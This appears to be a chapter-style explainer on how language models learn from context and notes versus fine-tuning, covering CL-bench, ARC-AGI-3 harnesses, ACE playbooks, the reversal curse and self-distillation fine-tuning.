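Known answers aren't always available. The method in *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* starts with a few correct examples, has the model label new ones, and adds a selection of these to the prompt. This can also add the model's mistakes. The freight company's model could label thousands of old documents, but if it misread 20250403 as 3 April every time, the prompt would repeat the error thousands of times.

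### Invented laws and unfamiliar manuals

At work, people often have to learn from material that isn't a neat list of examples, such as a product manual or a set of regulations. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, test whether language models can do this. The researchers, at Tencent and Fudan University, assembled 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. (*Continual Learning Bench*, which also goes by CL-Bench, is a different test, of whether systems improve with experience over a series of related tasks.)

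The experts made sure that models couldn't rely on their training. They invented some of the material, including the legal system of a fictional country, and altered real material, for example by changing mathematical definitions. The rest came from obscure or very recent sources. When the researchers removed the contexts as a check, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

The tasks are of four kinds:

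- applying specialist knowledge, as in judging a case under the fictional country's laws
- using an unfamiliar system of rules, such as a new game or programming language
- following a procedure from a manual
- working out a pattern from data, or reasoning about a simulated environment

Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements, and a model must meet all of them to solve a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 grades the models' work, and people who checked 100 graded answers found its judgements more than 90% accurate. A single grading error can still be enough to fail a correct answer.

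Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. Having GPT-5.1 reason for longer before answering raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

The models did worst at finding patterns in data and reasoning about simulations, with an average of about 12%. The small transformers that could recover a rule almost perfectly from a few dozen examples had trained on millions of rules of the same form, while a model working on *CL-bench* has to find out what form the rule takes.

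Newer models have made little progress. *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, reports results Tencent published in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24.8% and Tencent's own Hy3 scored 23.8%. Tencent helped create the benchmark and ran this comparison, so independent results would be useful. Other models have also come out since.

Everyday material is no easier. *CL-bench Life* (2026) has 405 tasks based on sources such as long group chats and scattered personal records. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of them, and the average was 13.8%.

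### Rules that models read and don't apply

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and one answer could have several. Of GPT-5.1's failures, 55.3% ignored something in the context, 61.5% used it wrongly and 35.3% broke a formatting instruction. Stronger models tended to ignore less of the context, but they misused it about as often as weaker models did. Every model whose results the study broke down by input length solved fewer tasks as the inputs got longer.

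In one task, the context was the manual for a fictional drone delivery system. A user wanted to send hazardous material in gusty wind and asked for a command that would skip the safety checks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contained no such command. But the safe alternative it wrote left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone or its destination. The response met two of the four requirements.

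Many failures are near misses like this. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks in the paper's runs. The gap is partly due to the scoring, which counts a task as solved only if every requirement is met. If a model had an independent 76% chance of meeting each requirement, it would solve a task with the average 16.6 requirements only about 1% of the time (0.76^16.6 ≈ 0.01). To solve even half of such tasks, it would have to meet about 96% of the requirements. The real solve rate is higher than 1% because the misses cluster in certain tasks.

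GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single requirement. In about three quarters of them, it missed a local rule about how to answer, such as a required label or the order of steps. Suppose a user asks the model to record anomalies in a stream of events, and the context requires a particular warning whenever an event number is skipped. An answer that finds the missing number but leaves out the warning is still wrong. Nearly all of these rules are in the context, but the user's question usually gives no hint of them.

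Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods, including several that search the context for relevant passages, and none improved the score by more than a point. This makes sense if the searches look for passages related to the question, since the missing rule may be in a seemingly unrelated section on record-keeping.

Their own method has four steps:

1. The model lists everything in the context that an acceptable answer must comply with.
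2. It writes a draft with that list in view.
3. It checks the draft against each item.
4. It repairs whatever fails.

This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. The gain seems to come from the list, since a list made for a different task lowered the score below its starting point, and a general round of criticism with the same amount of computing gave no real improvement. When asked for a list, the model covered 94.4% of the local rules that the graders checked, although it never saw the grading criteria. It didn't reliably look for these rules or follow them when it answered directly.

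*From Context to Skills* (2026) takes a related approach, adding written skills drawn from the context to a model's prompt. In its tests, this raised the share of tasks GPT-5.1 solved from 21.1% to 25.8%. The older GPT-4.1 rose from 11.1% to 16.5%, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's score without such skills. Even with these methods, more than 70% of the tasks remain unsolved.

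## Learning an unfamiliar game in one session, and keeping notes for the next

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games whose rules players learn by making moves and watching what happens. The games come with nothing to read, unlike the contexts in *CL-bench*, which included written material even when a model had to find a pattern for itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released the games in March 2026 and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

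### Games without instructions

Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing happens between turns. A model gets each grid as text. The foundation tells it only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

One game, known by the code tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer sees only coloured cells and has to discover by trial and error which shape they control, where it can go, what the guards do and what ends the level. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The foundation checked that a million random moves would not complete any level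 after the tutorial.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level that a model completes, it is

score = (h / a)²

where h is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, and a is the model's number. If people needed 10 actions, a model that needs 10 scores 100%, and one that needs 20 scores 25%. The run ends if the model uses five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those levels, it would score 10%. A model can earn a small bonus for beating the human number on a level, but no game can score above 100%.

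Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time before each move, so the score measures how much experience of the game it needed, regardless of how much computation it used.

The foundation states that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person would therefore not solve them all. OpenAI estimates from game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games. The main results come from 55 harder games that the foundation keeps private.

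### One model, two scores

When the games came out, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It keeps a model's visible replies, so the model can leave notes for itself, but it discards the private reasoning that many models write before they reply. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters,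 the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built for managing the model's context. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. After several hundred moves in tu93, the context would contain several hundred grids, most of them no longer useful. A summary could reduce them to how the patrols move, which routes the player has tried and what it planned to do next. Dropping the oldest messages instead might remove the only moves that had shown how the patrols behave.

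Neither feature changes the weights. In OpenAI's tests, using both raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote only a sixth as much text. Astra's two scores differ for a similar reason. The same model played under both harnesses, but one let it use more of its earlier work.

Astra's better result also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. It still came to about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

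TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best Standard score. Preserved reasoning alone can't easily explain this, because there should be little reasoning to preserve at that setting. Compaction may explain much of the gap, but ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

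On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many people instead compared Sol's score with the 99.9% Astra achieved on a different harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did so.

It is debatable which harness is fairer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as reports state the settings and the cost, but he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. The foundation had already seen that such harnesses can give misleading results. With one that researchers had designed around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. Harness choices also affect agents whose task is to train other models.

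### What the models learned while playing

Astra's visible notes give some idea of what it learned. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls to lengthen, shorten and turn coloured parts. One of Astra's notes read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three changes to the parts with colours 8 and 10. Another listed the position of each control.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. While playing tu93, it wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added others for combat, for the patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. These results reflect both the model and its tools, and the human testers had no such help.

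With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the release, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could complete. It now thinks that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

The improvement from one model to the next is harder to interpret because those models have different weights, and their developers may have trained them on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules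 in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The same question applies to Astra, which also came out after the format was public.

Even if developers trained for the format, the model still has to discover each private game's own rules. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real work.

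### Saving what one session taught

What Astra learns in a game lasts into the next session only if software saves it as text. Saved text can help a lot if the same task comes up again. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, by the agent software company Agno, reports that when a cheaper model, Gemini Flash, was given notes from GPT-5.6, its score on the public games rose from 37.33 to 96.42 and it used a third as many tokens. This is a vendor's own test, and if the notes came from the same games, they would work much like a walkthrough. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

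Notes are more valuable when they help with new tasks. This is the aim of ACE, a method that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tested on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out tasks in simulated email, file and other apps. ACE builds a set of notes that the researchers call a playbook. It divides the work into three roles:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the current playbook in its context, and marks which notes helped or misled it.
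2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and works out what went right or wrong.
3. The Curator turns those lessons into short new entries.

The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played all three roles, so a stronger model wasn't passing its knowledge to a weaker one.

Ordinary code then adds the new entries to the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often the Generator found it helpful or harmful. At the freight company, one entry might read "Dates in these files run year, day, month". An update can change that entry without changing the others. From time to time, software removes near-duplicate entries.

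Zhang and colleagues chose small updates because a model that rewrites all its notes after every task can lose most of them in a single rewrite. They saw this when they ran an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld. After 60 steps, its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it would have had without any notes.

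Compaction carries a similar risk, since it also replaces a long text with a shorter one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that each compaction can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. The company introduced an experimental feature in its coding tool Codex that lets Astra keep separate notes and search the earlier conversation for anything the notes leave out.

### Learning with and without the right answers

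Zhang and colleagues also tested ACE on two kinds of financial task. In FiNER, the model labels terms in company filings with one of 139 categories. In Formula, it applies financial concepts and does calculations. In some runs, the Reflector had the correct answers to the training tasks, while in others it had only observable results, such as whether a piece of code ran. The table gives percentages, and the AppWorld figures average four measures of success.

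| Playbook | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Built in training, with correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| Built in training, without them | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Updated during the test, without them | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

The first two playbooks were tested on a separate set of tasks, so the gains don't come only from memorized answers. In the last row, the model attempted each test task before learning from it. On AppWorld, it also started with a playbook from training, and it scored 56.1% when it started without one.

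On AppWorld, access to the correct answers made little difference, probably because the apps provide feedback of their own. If a command fails, the agent usually gets an error message that the Reflector can learn from. FiNER gives no sign of whether a label is right. Without the answers, the playbook brought almost no gain there when the model built it in training, and when the model updated it during the test, accuracy fell 3.4 points below the score with no playbook. Without answers, Dynamic Cheatsheet also did worse than no notes on both financial tasks.

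Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to notes "polluted" by misleading signals. Unlike a mistake in a single answer, a mistaken note can do harm after the session ends, because it goes back into the context for every later task. If the freight company's model had noted the wrong date order, its answers would agree with the note, and it might mark the note as helpful. The counters can help identify a bad note only if there is some evidence that the answers were wrong.

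An overall score can hide bad notes, since good ones may make up for them. Comparing performance with and without the notes, on tasks with known answers, shows whether they do more harm than good. Finding which note is at fault takes more work, though people can read the playbook and delete the entry.

ACE is fairly resistant to occasional bad advice. It still worked with a much weaker model as the Reflector, and it performed worse than the original model only when the researchers made every update harmful. But Zhang and colleagues say that if no model can extract useful lessons in some field, the playbook won't contain any. They add that a long playbook is redundant for tasks that need only one short rule.

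### What a playbook costs

Building a playbook takes repeated attempts at the training tasks but doesn't require training the weights. On AppWorld, ACE needed 357 attempts and about 2.6 hours. GEPA, a method that searches for a better prompt, needed 1,434 attempts and 15 hours, and raised the average score only to 46.4%. On FiNER, updating the playbook during the test cost $2.90, compared with $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

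The model also has to reread the playbook with each use, which adds to input costs. Providers can reduce this cost by storing the results of processing text that appears in many requests. In a test with GPT-5.1, ACE could reuse stored results for 91.8% of its input, which cut input costs by 82.6%.

People designed ACE's three-role procedure, and it stays fixed. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent revise the procedure for writing notes as well as the notes themselves. It reports higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts. The notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, which suggests that no single length suits them all.

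### Whether context and notes are enough

People build on what they already know as they work, an ability AI researchers call continual learning. Researchers disagree about how seriously its absence limits language models. The publication Transformer traces the recent argument to a June 2025 post by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and a major bottleneck to general intelligence that researchers wouldn't solve within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him.

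The main reason to think so is that a model with frozen weights can only consult its notes. Transformer compares it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Much of a human worker's value comes from learning on the job, without prepared lessons. Developers could update a model's weights continuously, but this can cause it to forget what it learned earlier, and there is some evidence that larger language models forget more. Mixing old training material with new can prevent this, but it is slow and expensive.

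By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. Transformer's account doesn't include the evidence or describe a method, so it is hard to judge how well founded their confidence was.

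Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, with longer contexts and better search through stored documents making up for frozen weights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more limited claim that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually.

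Some researchers want to change the models' design instead. Google's Titans adds a small memory module to a larger model. During use, the module updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising, while the main model's weights stay frozen.

The results from 2026 support the optimists about learning within a session. In March, the best model could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games, but by September, Astra could learn nearly all of them without any change to its weights. Models have also become better at using very long contexts. In one of OpenAI's tests, where a model must find particular items in a long conversation, Astra scored 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

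Patel's objection is mainly about much longer periods, for which the evidence is weaker. A game of ARC-AGI-3 takes a person about 20 minutes at most, and its rules don't change. Playbooks carry lessons to new tasks, but the tests of ACE covered similar tasks within one field, and some of the gains disappeared when the model got no feedback showing it was wrong. Updating the weights wouldn't solve that problem, because training on a mistaken lesson also makes it last.

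The disagreement is partly about what counts as continual learning. The freight company can teach a model its date format with a one-line note, so frozen weights are not much of a handicap there. Writing down everything an experienced clerk knows about customers, damaged documents and unusual shipments would be much harder. Patel and Sutskever's view is more convincing for this second kind of knowledge, unless developers can train the effect of a long set of notes into the weights without damaging what the model already knows.

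## The same facts learned from a prompt and by fine-tuning

A model often can't use a fact as well after fine-tuning on it as when the fact is in its prompt, which makes it harder to train a long set of notes into the weights. Suppose the freight company fine-tunes a model on the sentence "Code 417 is the Oslo depot". The model will probably learn to say what code 417 is, but it may fail to answer when asked for the Oslo depot's code. It would answer easily if the same sentence were in its prompt.

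Researchers call this problem the reversal curse. *LLMs trained on A is B fail to learn B is A* introduced the name and tested models on facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Models fine-tuned on sentences that began with the name couldn't give it when they saw only the description. Changing the training settings or the model didn't help, nor did paraphrasing each fact several ways, using a question-and-answer format, or adding extra examples that appeared in both orders.

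### Invented facts, given in two ways

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared two ways of giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts. In one, they put the training set, or a large part of it, in the prompt. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on the training set for 200 to 1,000 steps, then asked it questions without the facts in the prompt.

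The facts had to be new to the model. One dataset consists of 100 comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". For the largest dataset, the researchers took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced all the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". The facts still fit together as they do in the real world, but the model can't answer questions about gruds using what it learned about dogs in earlier training. As a check, the researchers tested the model on several of the datasets without giving it any of the facts, and it did about as well as chance.

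The researchers compared the probability the model gave to each possible answer and took the most probable one as its choice, rather than having the model write out an answer. For the hierarchy, they made the wrong options from words that appeared in true statements about other things, so the model couldn't guess from how familiar an answer looked.

### A reversal and a syllogism

The sentence "femp are more dangerous than glon" appeared in ten training examples, each with a different opening, such as "Did you know that". In the test, the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". The first follows from the training sentence.

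When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can refer to it while answering. Fine-tuning instead makes each word of the sentence more likely after the words before it, so it trains the model to produce "glon" after "femp are more dangerous than", but not to continue a sentence that starts with "glon".

In the second kind of test, a training example reads "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." It follows that all troff are yomp. The model had to pick this conclusion from six statements, which used "all", "some" or "no" to relate troff and yomp in either order.

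The fine-tuned model did better than chance on these syllogisms, but the model did much better with the facts in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word associations sometimes lead the fine-tuned model to the right answer. A model that links troff with glon, and glon with yomp, may also link troff with yomp. But if only some glon were yomp, the same link would mislead it, because those glon might not include any troff.

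The largest difference was on the celebrity questions. The model scored close to 100% with the facts in its prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning. Each question had one correct name and three wrong ones, so random guessing would have scored about 25%. Some of the other celebrities had appeared in training with the description before the name, and the fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to write after a description.

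The prompt's advantage was smaller on the nonsense comparisons. The invented words may be partly responsible, because the model also did much worse on the celebrity test when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense. The prompt's advantage could therefore be larger with ordinary names and words than it was in most of these tests.

### When fine-tuning could reverse a fact

In the hierarchy of invented animals and objects, fine-tuning alone produced more correct reversals than chance would explain. The facts in this dataset are connected to one another. If the training text contains "birds include eagles" and also "eagles have wings", a model can connect eagles with birds through their wings, without ever reversing the first sentence. Much of what people want a model to learn is connected in this way, so the reversal curse is probably less severe in practice than in tests on isolated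 facts about celebrities.

Even here, the model did substantially better on reversals when the facts were in its prompt, although the researchers included only an eighth of the documents because it did worse with longer prompts. With either method, questions remained hard when the training text gave only a category's parent category and the model had to infer everything else from that. For example, if the text said only that gruds are abmes, the model would need to infer that gruds are rony.

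The prompt's advantage also depends on the model. On some tests, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models from 2024. They think their results should extend to other models, because earlier researchers had found both the reversal curse and successful reversals from a prompt in several of them. The study did not include models that reason at length before answering.

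### Writing out the implications before training

If a model can draw the right conclusions from a text in its context, it can write them down, and developers can train it on them. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. In the first, they asked a model to rephrase each training sentence and state what followed from it. Their instructions gave the example of turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In the second, they put the entire training set in the context, repeated one document from it, and asked for everything that followed from that document in light of the rest. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original text together with these inferences.

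This raised the score on the celebrities from near zero to about the level the model reached with the facts in its prompt. It did better than putting the facts in the prompt on the nonsense comparisons and the syllogisms, and it even helped with questions that only rephrased the training facts.

The added sentences contain no new information about femp or glon. The original statement already implied the reversed one, and the extra computing made it explicit. Splitting the documents into separate sentences made the added inferences more useful, because when a document states the same fact in two ways, the model can predict the second version from the first and learns little from it.

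This remedy works best if someone can predict what people will ask. The instructions for single sentences included reversals, which were what the test measured. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) makes this point more generally by comparing language models with rats in experiments from the 1920s onwards. Rats that explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water, but went quickly to the right places when they later needed them. Training the weights, by contrast, tends to store only what helps with the task at hand. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" learns to answer whom Plato taught, but may still fail when asked who taught Aristotle.

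The alternative is to keep the original text and put it back into the context when it is relevant to a question. The researchers found that this improved results on many such tests. But the experiments used an ideal search that always included the relevant text, and a real search will sometimes miss it.

In all these experiments, a person decided which inferences to ask for, and the model wrote them. A system called SEAL goes further by training a model to write more useful training data for itself.

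### Where fine-tuning does better

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, April 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers taught models a formal language, which is a set of strings that a fixed grammar can produce. Their main language uses only the digits 1 to 9. For example, the symbol A15 expands to either A11 A12 A10 or A12 A10 A11. Then A11 becomes 65 or 645, A12 becomes 987 or 87, and A10 becomes 31 or 123, so one possible result is 658731. Further layers of rules combine such pieces into longer strings.

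The researchers tested 18 base models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion weights. Each model got up to 1,024 example strings without instructions, either in its prompt (as many as fitted) or as training data. To see whether a model had learned the language, they checked whether it gave valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones, such as 658732, that were one edit away from a valid string. The score, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random valid string above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

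After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. Scores for learning from the prompt varied much more, with model-family averages ranging from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen when the prompt held up to 32 examples. Fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods used the same number of examples, and its lead grew as that number rose. In a few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, learning from the prompt scored nearly as high.

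Ghosh and colleagues then tested the models on five altered grammars, without showing them any examples from these. The first changed one rule, so that A10 could become 132 instead of 123. Each of the others changed one more rule than the last. The two methods performed about equally, and both worked well only on the grammar with one changed rule.

In-context learning was also more sensitive than fine-tuning to the choice of symbols. When the researchers kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that were rare in pre-training, performance fell most for in-context learning. The nonsense names had a similar effect on Gemini.

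Earlier comparisons of the two methods reached conflicting conclusions, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to unequal conditions. Some comparisons gave the methods different numbers of examples or used different models, and one that favoured prompting fine-tuned for only one pass through the data. Their study gave both methods the same data but not the same amount of computing, since fine-tuning uses more at the start and prompting uses more each time the model is run.

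### Why the two results are compatible

In the formal-language study, the test strings had the same form as the training strings, so every example was direct practice for the test, whereas Lampinen and colleagues asked about facts in a form that training had not covered. In their hierarchy dataset, prompting's advantage over fine-tuning was fairly small when a question only rephrased a training fact and much larger for reversals and syllogisms.

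A model with the original fact in its prompt can infer the reversed fact. But nothing in the first grammar implies that 123 will become 132 in the altered grammar, which may be why neither method had an advantage there.

A smaller experiment by Lampinen and colleagues shows the same pattern as the formal-language study. They invented "derivatoids", a procedure that rewrites mathematical expressions by made-up rules. One rule adds the exponent to the coefficient and then raises the exponent by 2, so 3x² becomes 5x⁴. With a few examples, the model usually did better when they were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding more examples to the prompt barely changed its performance, while fine-tuning on more examples kept improving it.

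The choice of model probably also matters. Ghosh and colleagues used base models, most of them quite small. Fine-tuning beat prompting on some tests even with the smaller Gemini.

Fine-tuning is a sensible choice for a freight company with thousands of documents in one date format. It is riskier for facts about depots and customers, because a question may reverse the order in which the training text states a fact. For those facts, the company would do better to keep the text available to the model or to train on the implications as well.

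These conclusions may not hold for ordinary language. When Ghosh and colleagues tried MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence implies another, fine-tuning also did better on kinds of text that were not in the training examples. They suspect that the new kinds of text were not really a different task, and that at least one of the models had seen the data before.

### Self-distillation

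In distillation, a student model learns to match the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. In self-distillation, the student and teacher are the same model, but the teacher has extra information in its context.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call their version Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, or SDFT. It needs a set of questions, each with a demonstration, meaning an example of a good response to that question. Training repeats four steps:

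1. The student sees only the question and writes a response.
2. The teacher sees the question and the demonstration, along with a request to answer in its own words. It doesn't write anything. Software records the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens at each point in the student's response.
3. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small part of the way towards the student's new ones.

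The loss is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

L(θ) = D_KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x,c)) = E[log π_θ(y|x) − log π(y|x,c)]

Here x is the question and c is the demonstration. The student, with weights θ, gives its response y the probability π_θ(y|x), and the teacher gives the same response the probability π(y|x,c). E is the average over the student's responses. The loss is large when the student often generates responses to which the teacher gives a low probability, and it is zero when both give every response the same probability.

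Suppose the question is which month 20250403 refers to. The student gives April a probability of 80% and March 20%. The teacher has seen a demonstration in the company's format and gives April 10% and March 90%. Using natural logarithms, the loss is

0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36

If training brings the student to 50% for each month, the loss falls to about 0.51. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results from the reverse arrangement, which averages over the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. It is also zero when the two agree.)

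They show that minimising this loss amounts to a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward for a response is

r = log π(y|x,c) − log π_θ(y|x)

In the example, the reward for March is log(0.9/0.2), about 1.5, and the reward for April is log(0.1/0.8), about −2.1. The student gets a reward for whatever the demonstration makes more likely, so SDFT doesn't need a verifier, but it does need correct demonstrations.

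### Why the student trains on its own responses

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on the demonstrations, so the model only sees text in which everything so far is right. When it later makes a mistake, it has to continue from a situation that training didn't cover, and errors can build up. In SDFT, the student makes its mistakes during training and learns from the teacher's probabilities what would have been better at each point. Researchers call this on-policy training.

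Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the teacher alone could account for the gains. They trained students on responses that the teacher had written, using the same demonstrations. This worked better than ordinary SFT but not as well as training on the student's own responses.

If the teacher's weights stay fixed, the teacher doesn't benefit from anything the student learns, and the final results are worse. If the teacher always has the same weights as the current student, and differs only in seeing the demonstration, small random changes can compound until training breaks down. Moving the teacher's weights slowly toward the student's avoids both problems.

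### What a model forgets

Forgetting happens because a model uses the same weights for many abilities, while the SFT loss measures only how well the model predicts the example answers. SFT also pushes the model towards the exact wording of the examples, even when the model would have given an equally good answer in other words.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights. They trained it separately on undergraduate chemistry questions, on choosing the right command for a software tool, and on medical questions. After each kind of training, they tested it on six standard benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. It averaged 65.5% on these before training. The table gives percentages.

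| New task | Score before | After SFT | After SDFT | Six benchmarks after SFT | Six benchmarks after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT taught the new tasks better than SFT and did much less damage to the model's other abilities. Scores on some benchmarks fell by more than the average. After SFT on chemistry, the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 74.3% to 35.3%, while the score on a test of common sense rose slightly. SDFT also lowered the IFEval score, but only to 66.8%.

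A model can recover some of what it forgets. One method first applies SFT, then trains the model to match the original model on general prompts. After SFT on chemistry, this second step raised the average score on six benchmarks from 53.4% to 60.2%, with almost no loss on the chemistry task.

Shenfeld and colleagues think that SDFT forgets less because it keeps the model closer to the original. On the tool task, the KL divergence from the original model was 1.26 for the SFT model and 0.68 for the SDFT teacher. The demonstration changes what the teacher does on the task without changing its usual way of writing.

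SDFT also helps models that reason before answering. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2% on the medical questions before training. The demonstrations gave answers without reasoning, and SFT on them shortened the model's responses and cut its score to 23.5%. With SDFT, the responses stayed almost as long as before and the score rose to 43.7%.

In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model the three tasks in turn. With SFT, its performance on each task dropped once training moved to the next, while SDFT preserved its performance on all three. Three tasks is a short sequence, though, and the researchers acknowledge that some forgetting remains.

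*iSDFT* (2026) argues that the design of SDFT is partly at fault. At every token, SDFT pulls the student all the way towards the teacher, instead of using the teacher only to set the direction of the update. In continual learning terms, this gives the greatest possible weight to new learning over stability.

### From articles to lasting knowledge

Shenfeld and colleagues also used SDFT to teach the model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its pre-training. They had GPT-5 write questions and answers about the articles. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

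After training on the articles themselves, the model answered only 9% of the direct questions fully correctly. SFT on the questions and answers reached 80%, and SDFT reached 89%. The original model scored 91% with the right article in its prompt. On the indirect questions, SFT scored 80%, SDFT 98%, and the original model with the article 100%. SDFT therefore made the model nearly as accurate without the article as the original model was with it, at least on these questions. The researchers did not test reversals.

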